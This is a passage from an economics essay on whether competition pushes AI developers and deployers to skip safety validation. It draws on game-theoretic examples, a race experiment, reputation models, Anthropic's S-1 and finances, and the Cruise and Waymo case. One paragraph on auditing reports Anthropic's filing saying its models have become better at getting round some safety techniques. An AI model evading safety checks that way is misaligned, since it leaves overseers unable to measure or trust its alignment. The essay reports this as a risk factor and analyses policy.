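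Finally, firms disagree about the risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that some developers could be overconfident about their own systems' safety or dismissive of the harm. If a firm publishes its risk estimates, a reader can compare them with its later incidents. Even a modest disagreement can change a firm's decision. In the worked release example, a system has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe and an unsafe release costs five times the profit from a safe one, so releasing without a test loses money on average. A firm that put the chance at one in seven would expect to make 6/7 − 5/7, or about 0.14, of the profit from a safe release, and would release at once with or without a rival. If several firms make honest but different estimates, the most optimistic one releases first.

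### One firm with more to lose

Suppose one of the two firms in the worked example counts an unsafe release as a loss of 9 instead of 5. It may have a larger business to lose, or its owners may care more about the public. The other inputs stay the same, including the perfect test and the equal weight on both periods.

This cautious firm waits whatever its rival does. Suppose the first mover keeps a share *k* of 0.8. If the rival waits, the cautious firm expects to lose 1 in the first period (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) and 0.344 overall by releasing early, but to gain 0.44 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the cautious firm expects to lose 0.06 by doing the same, but to gain 0.224 by waiting. It would wait even if the first mover kept the whole market.

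The ordinary firm still counts an unsafe release as costing 5. If it knows that its rival will wait, its choice depends only on *k*:

| Share kept by first mover (*k*) | Ordinary firm gets by waiting | Ordinary firm gets by releasing early | Result | Cautious firm then gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.384 | Both wait | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.456 | Only the ordinary firm releases early | 0.224 |

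At *k* = 0.7, two ordinary firms play an assurance game and may race because they distrust each other. One cautious firm prevents this race, and it need not be very cautious, since at this *k* any firm that puts the loss from failure above 5.44 waits whatever its rival does.

At *k* = 0.8 the ordinary firm still releases early and serves the whole market alone for a period. If harm grows with the number of users, the expected early harm is no lower than in a race, because two firms that each have half the market and a 0.2 chance of an accident do as much damage on average as one such firm with the whole market. If a single unsafe system could do the full damage however few people used it, restraint does reduce the danger, because the chance that at least one early system is unsafe falls from 0.28 to 0.2.

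The effect of a difference between firms depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, a cautious firm prevents the race if its rival believes it is cautious. If the firm keeps its caution to itself, a nervous rival may release early needlessly. Evidence of caution is most convincing when it is hard to take back, such as a contract with customers or an auditor who has the right to publish. A pledge that the firm can rewrite next month is less convincing. The rival also has to see how far along the cautious firm is, as Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities implies.

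In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's caution is not enough to stop the ordinary firm from releasing early, so buyers or rules have to reduce its gain from doing so. The reduction can be smaller when the rival is cautious. At *k* = 0.8, the ordinary firm gains only 0.016 by releasing ahead of a rival that it knows will wait. An expected penalty of 0.02, or 2% of one period's profit, would stop it, and so would buyers giving the late firm 23% of the market instead of 20%. Two ordinary firms that distrust each other would need a penalty of more than 0.116. The penalty needed when the rival is cautious rises with the first-mover advantage, to 0.088 at *k* = 0.9.

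If tests are poor, a firm's reputation for caution may simply let its rival release first. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the test catches 80% of unsafe ones and *k* is 0.6. If its rival waits, an ordinary firm gets 0.28 by releasing first and 0.22 by waiting too. If the rival has already released, the firm gets 0.32 by waiting to learn from the rival's experience and 0.30 by releasing. Each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other, so if one has convincingly promised to wait, the other will release first.

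A longer time horizon does not necessarily make a firm careful either. If the ordinary firm gives the second period twice the weight of the first, then at *k* = 0.7 the customers it would keep by releasing early are worth 0.288 to it instead of 0.144. The expected first-period loss from an untested release is still 0.2, so the firm releases early even against a cautious rival. Patience favours validation only if an accident would also lose the firm future customers.

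### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether real decision-makers act more cautiously when a rival is careful. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, each person running a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

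The winner's chance of losing all their earnings was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds, in a group with a 60% maximum, had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% races, which they added later, did produce more Unsafe choices than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regression coefficients agree with this one.)

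The payoffs may explain why maximum risks of 60% and 90% looked so similar. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also does so expects 59. Playing Unsafe once wins the race by half a step. Even with a 90% maximum, the risk of losing everything is only 10%, so the player expects about 99 if the opponent does not respond. Polborn's model implies that firms drop their restrictions in a contest like this, where a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

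The findings that gave the paper its title come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high (coefficients of 0.607 to 0.863, depending on the specification). Each additional step of lead in the race was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296).

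The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The coefficient is significant (p = 0.048) in only one of the four specifications that include race position. When the regression leaves out the player's first choice, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). The coefficient also applies only to players in pairs where both had just played Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the same regression implies that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

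The effect of the opponent's last move is more robust, but it also shrinks. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs playing less safely than others throughout, the coefficient is 0.282 (p = 0.057). They warn against reading any of these figures as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

Still, players' attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour, while their opponents' behaviour probably did. If firms act like the players, a rival's behaviour is a better guide to what a firm will do than its executives' attitudes to risk. The experiment does not test what happens when one firm has more to lose than the other, because both players in a pair always faced the same maximum risk. The players also had no customers, regulators or reputation.

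*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same race and found that their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Firms that came to rely on similar models for advice about releases might become more alike.

### Who competes with whom

Firms can also differ in their connections. Research on this starts from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which identical players are all equally likely to meet. Unsafe players develop faster than safe ones by a factor *s* and lose everything with probability *p*. Players tend to copy others who do better. When a large prize is close, everyone gains from all playing safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe play spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

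With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the players end up developing unsafely, although they would all be better off developing safely. Under the model's payoffs, the game in this range is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 0.67 and an assurance game above that.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues put the same players on networks. On a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most players have few, unsafe play fell in almost all the conditions they tried. The likely reason is that a hub takes part in many races at once and earns more in total, so its neighbours copy it. A hub that cuts corners then earns less from racing against neighbours who do the same, while a safe hub keeps doing well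 among safe neighbours. When they divided each player's earnings by its number of links, the reduction in unsafe play almost disappeared.

Players in these networks differ in whom they interact with but have the same costs, risks and goals, so the result does not show that firms with different motives race less. Cimpeanu and colleagues come closest to modelling a difference in motive with "zealots", players who always choose safe development. Zealots in the hubs had influence far out of proportion to their number. When the final prize was distant, one zealot among a thousand players, placed in the largest hub, was usually enough to make everyone develop safely, though in some of those cases the players would have gained from taking more risk.

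Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that the real network of AI developers is uncertain. A handful of developers that all compete with one another is close to a network in which everyone meets everyone, where network structure doesn't help. The hub pattern seems more plausible among deployers, which compete in many separate trades and may watch a few prominent firms. A hospital chain that insisted on full validation could influence smaller hospitals that never compete with one another.

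### "If we do not, someone else will"

A firm that skips validation can argue that its restraint would change nothing, because a rival would serve the same customers with an equally untested product. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the replacement logic and find it among arms sellers, companies that pay bribes and doctors who overprescribe opioids. The argument assumes that the firm would like to behave well but would lose customers if it did. It also assumes that the firm cares about the consequences rather than about whether it took part in causing them, and that buyers prefer the supplier with lower standards, perhaps because they do not bear the harm or do not understand what they are buying.

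In the worked example, the excuse is correct at *k* = 0.8 if harm grows with the number of users, because a firm that waits while its rival releases does not lower the expected early harm. At *k* = 0.7 the excuse is false, because the rival would rather wait too, and the firm that uses it may be causing the race it complains about. The excuse is therefore a claim about what rivals would do, and a firm that uses it ought to have evidence.

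Dewatripont and Tirole's main result is more surprising. They show that under certain conditions, the strength of competition has no effect on a firm's standards. Let *a* be the firm's standard and α the weight it gives to other people's welfare. The firm raises its standard until

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

*W*′ is the harm per customer that one more validation step averts, *c*′ is what the step costs the firm per customer, and φ′ is the discount buyers would want in return. Suppose a firm values a dollar of other people's welfare at half a dollar of its own profit, and the step costs $1 per customer, including the discount. The firm takes the step if it averts more than $2 of harm per customer. The number of rivals does not appear in the formula, so the firm would make the same choice with one rival or with twenty.

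Competition has two effects that cancel out. It makes customers easier to lose, so a firm loses more of them by being careful. It also cuts the profit on each customer, so the firm gives up less when it loses one.

This requires that firms care about harm in proportion to what they sell, that they can change their prices freely, and that the cost of a higher standard grows in proportion to sales. AI developers do not meet the cost condition, because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. Suppose one more round of tests costs $100 million and buyers do not mind the wait. A developer with 100 million customers pays $1 per customer and, if it values welfare as before, runs the tests if they avert more than $2 of harm per customer. If five such developers share those customers equally, each pays $5 per customer and runs the tests only if they avert more than $10 of harm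 per customer, so competition lowers standards simply by dividing the market.

Deployers can come closer to meeting the condition. At Nolla Health, for example, a physician checks a fixed share of an AI system's prescriptions, so the cost of checking rises with the number of patients.

Free products don't meet the condition that prices can adjust. Many consumer chatbots cost nothing, so their makers cannot offer a discount to users who dislike late releases or frequent refusals. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices cannot move, stronger competition lowers standards if buyers prefer the supplier with lower standards and raises them if buyers prefer the more careful one. A developer could therefore face pressure to lower standards in its free app and to raise them in its sales to hospitals.

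Differences between firms also break the result, and they can make a race worse. A careful firm whose buyers do not value its care has to charge less to keep them, but its price must still cover its costs. As competition intensifies, that limit forces it to give up some of its standards. In the extreme case, every firm falls to the level of the least scrupulous profit-seeking one, in what Dewatripont and Tirole call a race to the ethical bottom. Even a market made up entirely of nonprofits falls to that level if one company that cares only about profit enters. The two economists see signs of this in American hospitals, where nonprofits facing more competition from for-profit hospitals put more weight on financial results when they paid and replaced their managers.

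In this model, competition makes firms lose their standards if they differ but not if they are identical. But the model assumes that buyers prefer laxity and that firms compete on price. In the worked example, firms compete to be early, and a cautious rival makes the other firm less afraid of missing out. Which of these better fits a given market depends mainly on whether the careful firm loses customers because of its price or its timing.

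Laboratory experiments bear on the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole describe one by Falk, Neuber and Szech, in which people could take 10 euros or give up the money to save a mouse's life. Many more people took the money when all eight members of a group had to give it up to save the mouse than when a single person's choice decided the matter. The replacement logic predicts this of people who care about consequences. In an experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao, sellers chose both a price and whether to make a clean or a polluting product, and stronger competition did not reduce their concern for the people hurt by the pollution. Bartling and Özdemir later found that the excuse has less force where a strong social norm opposes the conduct.

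### Whether cautious firms survive

Another objection is that firms do differ, but the differences may not last. A cautious firm releases later and earns less, so it has less money for computing power and may lose researchers who want to work on the best models. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that if safety and capabilities work compete for resources, actors who invest less in safety may scale up faster over time. Incautious firms would eventually make up most of the market, even if no firm became less cautious.

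In the worked example, at *k* = 0.8, the cautious firm expects to earn about half as much as its early rival (0.224 against 0.456). The actual results are further apart. Four times in five, the early firm's product is safe, and it earns 1.8 or 2 over the two periods while the cautious firm earns 0.2 or nothing. Otherwise the early firm loses 5. An investor who compares the two after one release will usually conclude that the early firm is better managed.

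Accidents also select against careless firms, but slowly. If each untested release has an independent 20% chance of causing an accident, 33% of the firms that make five such releases would avoid an accident, and these would probably be the largest firms in the market. With a 1% chance per release, 95% would get through five releases without one. Selection can therefore remove firms whose products fail often, but it does almost nothing about rare disasters, where it favours the firms that ignore the risk.

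Careful firms can attract staff and funding even when they are slower. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, some employees accept lower pay, and some investors lower returns, to be part of a firm with higher standards. This lowers the firm's costs, and the effect persists under even the most intense competition, which is not true of managers' scruples. It is an empirical question whether the savings in AI are large enough to offset the cost of being careful. If researchers at a careful developer give up enough pay to cover its extra validation, the firm loses only time. Outsiders can look for evidence of this in staff departures and in the terms on which the firm raises money.

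Whether careful firms end up with fewer customers can depend on whether prices are flexible. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices are fixed and buyers prefer laxity, the less ethical firm gets the larger share of the market. When prices are flexible, an ethical firm with enough careless rivals can end up larger than they are, because it cuts its prices to keep customers away from worse suppliers. It can cut prices only while it covers its costs, so this works better for a wealthy firm than for a new one.

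The disadvantage also depends on the reward for speed. At *k* = 0.6 in the worked example, a firm loses nothing by waiting, so selection does not work against it. Askell and colleagues limit their pessimistic analysis to races in which several companies are competing to stay ahead and no leader has yet secured its position. A developer whose customers would stay for other reasons can test for longer than one that has to win them again with each model.

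Laws and liability that apply to every firm protect the cautious ones, because they remove part of the advantage of being careless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that some actors may operate beyond the reach of such rules. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shield the most ethical suppliers from intense competition with profit-seeking ones than weaken competition across the whole market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer to the race to AGI improves welfare in some circumstances. Such a developer would not depend on investors who reward speed, but it would need a government willing to pay for a model that arrives late.

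## Testing whether reputation can keep standards high

A private firm funds its validation from customer revenue, so a careful firm survives only if its care earns something back. In the standard account, that return comes from repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. They answered that the firm charges more than its costs, and customers who discover that it has cheated stop buying. The firm keeps its promise if the profits it would lose are worth more than the money it would save by cheating.

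If the price only covers costs, a firm has no future profits to lose by cheating on quality. It cheats, buyers expect it to, and nobody sells the better product. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large a mark-up is needed to prevent this. In his model, the mark-up also repays firms for selling good products cheaply before buyers had reason to trust them.

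### When keeping quality up pays

Suppose a firm sells one unit per period at price *p*. A validated unit costs *cH* to supply and an unvalidated one costs less, *cL*. Buyers cannot see the difference and pay the same for both. The discount factor *d* is the weight the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If the firm cuts validation, buyers find out at the detection rate *q*, and once they do, the firm never sells again.

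- **A firm that always validates** earns *p* − *cH* every period. Weighting each period by *d* relative to the one before gives a total of (*p* − *cH*)/(1 − *d*).
- **A firm that always cuts** earns *p* − *cL* in the first period. It earns the same in the next only if buyers have noticed nothing, which has probability 1 − *q*, so each period counts for *d*(1 − *q*) of the one before. The total is (*p* − *cL*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

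Validating pays if

(*p* − *cH*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*p* − *cL*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)),

which rearranges to

*p* − *cH* ≥ (*cH* − *cL*) × (1 − *d*)/(*dq*).

The left side is the reputation premium. It has to be larger if validation is expensive, the firm is impatient, or buyers are slow to find out that the firm skipped validation.

Take a price of 10, costs of 7 and 5, and a discount factor of 0.9. Always validating is then worth 3/0.1 = 30. Cutting brings in 5 per period until buyers notice, and for that to be worth no more than 30, the detection rate must be at least 7%. Buyers could take more than a dozen periods on average to find out, and the firm would still validate. Lower the price or shorten the horizon, and the margin for slow buyers shrinks:

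| Price | Discount factor | Value of always validating | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 30 | 7% |
| 7.6 | 0.9 | 6 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 10 | 29% |
| 7.6 | 0.7 | 2 | No rate is high enough |

In the last row, one period of cutting brings in 2.6, more than a lifetime of validating does, so the firm cuts even if it is certain that buyers will find out.

An earlier version of Shapiro's paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. Shapiro shows that slow or uncertain detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate. He also finds that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium that good firms need, because it reduces how much a firm can save by cheating. If a rule kept the cost of the worst legal product at 6 instead of 5, the required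 detection rate in the second row would fall from 37% to 19%. A modest rule can therefore make a weak reputation effect sufficient.

The assumption that buyers completely abandon a firm that cheats is generous. If the firm loses only a fifth of its profit when buyers find out, and validates from then on, the required detection rate is five times as high, so the 7% in the first row becomes 37%. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm also expands its sales while its reputation lasts. An AI developer can do this faster than most manufacturers, because one release reaches all its customers at once and only computing power limits how much it sells.

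### What rivals do to the premium

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm cannot win customers by cutting its price, so competitors cannot erode the premium. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, drops that assumption. If buyers always find out by the end of the period, the lowest price at which firms in the example validate is 7.22. Suppose every firm charges 7.22, and a firm with half the market offers its product at its cost of 7 for a single period.

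Kranton shows that buyers have no reason to suspect that a discounted product is untested. The firm's temptation to cheat depends on the cost it would save now and the profits it expects later, and today's price affects neither. A firm that offers a discount gives up one period's profit on half the market, but it gains overall if it keeps a further 5.6% of the market afterwards. Because every rival has the same incentive, the price cannot stay at 7.22, and below that level no firm validates.

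The result fails if the new customers leave when the discount ends, if firms tacitly agree not to undercut one another, or if the firm's sales become more erratic. Erratic sales matter because a firm is most tempted to cheat when it has unusually many customers at once. In Kranton's formula, a firm whose sales can reach twice their average needs twice the premium. AI developers' sales surge at each launch, which is also when they decide how much to validate.

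Competition can also help keep standards high, because it gives dissatisfied customers somewhere else to go. Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* starts from Bengt Holmström's argument about a monopolist that always works hard. Its customers become so sure of its quality that they blame any failure on bad luck, so the firm no longer has a reason to work hard and begins to slack. In Hörner's model, customers can compare the firm with its rivals. They stay only if they think it is better than the others, and one bad experience is enough to make them switch. Good firms then work hard in every period.

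Strict customers also punish careful firms for bad luck. If careful firms satisfy their customers 95% of the time, only 60% of them get through ten periods without a failure, and the rest go out of business.

Kranton's argument is about customers who follow a discount and Hörner's is about customers who leave after a disappointment, but these are often the same people. A developer can keep its price up if its customers find it hard to switch, but those customers will also tolerate lower quality. Reputation would do most to keep standards high if AI buyers switched readily over quality and reluctantly over price. Large companies with their own testing staff may behave this way, but people choosing a free app probably do not.

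### Whether buyers would find out

Users soon notice some AI faults, such as a travel chatbot quoting the wrong fare. But Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) argue in *AI as a Credence Good* that much of AI's quality is hard to judge even after use. Economists call such products credence goods. A fluent answer may contain invented citations. A program may fail only in rare cases, so a user who never encounters one keeps trusting the supplier.

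*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that even when customers judge quality imperfectly, better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. But reputation fails when feedback never arrives, or arrives after the user has acted on an AI's advice.

A customer who discovers a fault can't tell directly whether the firm skipped testing, because tested systems also fail. An untested system may also work for years. Suppose that skipped tests cause a visible accident in 2% of years and that investigators trace half of those accidents to the missing tests, so the detection rate is 1% a year. If costs are 7 with testing and 5 without, and the discount factor is 0.9, firms will test only if the price is at least about 29. If an auditor also examines the firm one year in three, spots missing tests three times out of four and publishes the result, the detection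 rate rises to about 26%, and firms will test at a price of 7.86. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an occasional, imperfect audit can do more to keep standards high than waiting for accidents.

Auditors of AI developers face obstacles that this arithmetic leaves out. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators, some of whom have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders. It adds that models now reveal less of how they reach their answers. Developers also have trouble seeing inside their own systems. Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public, on 26 October 2026. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company states there that its models have become better at getting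 round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An auditor could still check whether a developer ran its tests, but it is harder to establish whether the tests found everything.

A published audit helps only if buyers can use it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, two firms choose between a standard system and a more reliable one. Only some users understand the certificate that distinguishes the two systems, but all users notice that the reliable one is slower.

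In a numerical example using their formulas, the extra reliability is worth 1.5 to each user and costs the firm 0.3 per user, while the delay reduces each user's benefit by 0.2. Society therefore gains 1 for every user who gets the better system. Building it costs a further 0.2, and two firms that both offer the standard system would each earn 0.5. If the certificate is free, upgrading is profitable only if at least 70% of users understand it. If only 30% do, both firms keep the standard system, although one upgrade would be worth about 0.3 to society after all costs.

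Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. A bank that employs people to read evaluation reports may be on the right side of the 70% threshold, but the users of a consumer chatbot almost certainly are not.

### What buyers pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that safety attracts customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Amodei has a commercial interest in saying so, but there is also some market evidence.

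Developers pay more for some models than for others. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. If both figures cover the same month, Anthropic's customers were paying at least roughly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else.

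This premium could reflect trust, but it could equally reflect better code. Anthropic's 2026 results point towards model quality. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter but by 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of the company's models and OpenAI had released an impressive rival. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. If customers were paying mainly for trustworthiness, their spending should have held up better through a run of disappointing models.

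More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Some of that revenue came from loyal customers moving to the newest version. Still, last year's careful work brings in little revenue unless this year's model is also good.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos is hard to interpret as evidence. In April 2026, the company held the model back from the public because it judged the risk too high, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. Its valuation was then about $380 billion, and it was several times that by the autumn. But revenue was growing very fast, and announcing that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its power, so even an investor who cared nothing for safety would have had reason to be impressed.

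It is also hard to tell from share prices whether investors punish poor validation. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day that reporters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, its new chatbot. Google could easily have checked the advertisement, but many investors took the error as a sign that the company had fallen behind Microsoft, which had just shown off its own AI search. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how investors would treat a firm that was ahead but careless. For most of the time since then, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that could react to their mistakes.

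To isolate the effect of trust, a study would have to compare how buyers behave when the model stays the same and only the assurance changes. It could compare their behaviour before and after a bad audit is published, if no new release coincides with it. It could also compare demand for two versions of one model, only one of which has passed an outside review. Sales by a company that has just launched its best model cannot isolate trust, because buyers may be responding to the better model.

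The margin does not look safe, whatever buyers are paying for. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July. Costs have fallen too, so the price cuts do not measure the premium directly. Thezvi puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%. That is closer to the margin of about 8% at a price of 7.6 in the worked example than to the 30% margin at a price of 10, so Anthropic is nearer to the case that needs fast detection. The comparison understates what Anthropic would lose if its customers left, because it would still owe much of the rent on its computers.

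### How far ahead developers look

A firm's discount factor depends on how likely it thinks it is to survive, as well as on its temperament. Suppose a firm would give next period's profit a weight of 0.9 if it were certain to stay in business. If it thinks there is a 22% chance that it will go out of business, the weight falls to 0.7, and the detection rate needed in the example rises from 7% to 29%. Anything that makes developers doubt their survival has this effect, including the risk of running out of money or permanently losing a race.

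Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and its operations generated cash during the first half of the year. But it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak calculates is nearly 13 years of revenue at the first-half pace. Customers pay by use, while much of the company's cost is fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. A developer in this position can be careful for a quarter, but perhaps not for a year if that makes it fall behind.

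Listing on a stock market could make AI firms think even more short-term. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions, and OpenAI has since put off its listing until 2027. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from part of this pressure by arranging to hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for giving public shareholders "zero voice" in running the company. It also means that shareholders cannot dismiss the founders over a late release, though the founders will still need to raise money.

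Reputation does less to keep standards high when a developer believes a lead will soon be decisive. A developer that expects one firm to win nearly everything within two years has little reason to care what customers will think of it after that. Anthropic writes in its S-1 that AI offers "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. On thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

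Anthropic's results allow a rough calculation. Thezvi puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so a margin of 11% makes about $1.8 billion in profit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an extra month of testing on each new model costs a tenth of revenue every quarter, or $1.7 billion. These are the detection rates per quarter at which the testing pays for itself:

| Weight on next quarter's profit | Detection costs all profit | Detection costs a tenth of profit |
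|---|---|---|
| 0.975 (about 10% interest a year) | 2.3% | 23% |
| 0.75 (expects the race to end soon) | 30% | No rate is high enough |

Current profit understates what a fast-growing company has to lose, so these figures would be lower for such a company. Even so, they differ greatly between the corners of the table. A developer that expects to be in business for decades, and whose customers would leave over a scandal, should test for the extra month even if it is very unlikely to be caught skipping it. On these numbers, a developer that expects a decisive race and forgiving customers should skip the extra month, however good the auditors are.

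Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ..." according to Yeni Şafak. NDTV Profit reports that the company says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

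Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, and companies about to go public routinely publish long lists of risks. The passages do not show that Anthropic has ever borne this cost or refused to. Thezvi, who read the document closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and points out that Anthropic wants industry-wide slowdowns and does not offer to slow down alone. If safety won more customers than it lost, the company would have good reason to tell investors so. Amodei does make that argument, but the risk factors describe a cost.

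### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a test of reputation in an AI market, because their accidents happen in public. In August 2023, California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Cruise belonged mainly to General Motors, and Waymo to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. Within days Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. It recalled 950 vehicles, its chief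 executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo kept driving in the same city. California let it expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, and by April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. In February 2026, it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. It has kept its passengers despite accidents of its own and several software recalls, including one after a car drove into a utility pole.

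The penalty for Cruise was quick and nearly total, and it did not spread to its competitor, which is how reputation is supposed to work. But passengers never had the chance to leave, because the state took the cars off the road first. The false account of the crash probably did as much harm as the crash. General Motors also cited the cost of expanding and growing competition when it closed the business, so lost trust was not the only cause. The prospect of such a penalty did not prevent the failures at Cruise, which was expanding quickly, with a rival in the same streets and an owner whose patience was limited.

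Waymo's success is just as hard to attribute, because it started earlier, had driven more miles and had a richer parent company. In this business customers are also buying a safe ride, so trust and product quality are almost the same thing. They are different things for a language model that writes excellent code but could also help someone build a weapon.

The two companies also had separate reputations, which developers of AI models may lack. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry shares the loss. If five equal firms share it, the firm responsible bears a fifth, and the detection rate needed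 in the first row of the example again rises from 7% to 37%. A shared reputation therefore weakens careless firms' incentive to change, though it gives careful firms a reason to want rules for them.

### A buyer that objected to the limits

Anthropic's largest public dispute over safety in 2026 was with a customer, the US military, that wanted fewer restrictions. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan's account of the litigation, which covers events through October, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August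 and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

None of this shows that buyers punish validation. The Pentagon objected to limits on what it could do with a model, and an army has as much use for a well-tested model as any other buyer. The limits would have inconvenienced the buyer to protect people who are not customers, such as those the government might surveil or shoot. Dewatripont and Tirole's model covers this case, in which buyers prefer the supplier with the lower standard, so a reputation for firmness loses the firm a sale.

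It is unclear how much the dispute cost Anthropic overall. Its revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, despite the loss of federal business. Some consumers seem to have approved, since its Claude app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within days of the ban. But downloading a free app takes little commitment, and Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. It expects that some customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

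A government can also do more than stop buying. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline. Fortune (2026) observed that investors now had to consider a government willing to switch off Anthropic's flagship product overnight. When a state is both a buyer and a regulator, a firm that offends it can lose other customers too. A developer might reasonably conclude that limits on use are riskier than thorough testing, because no customer of this importance has objected to testing.

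### Harm that reputation does not price

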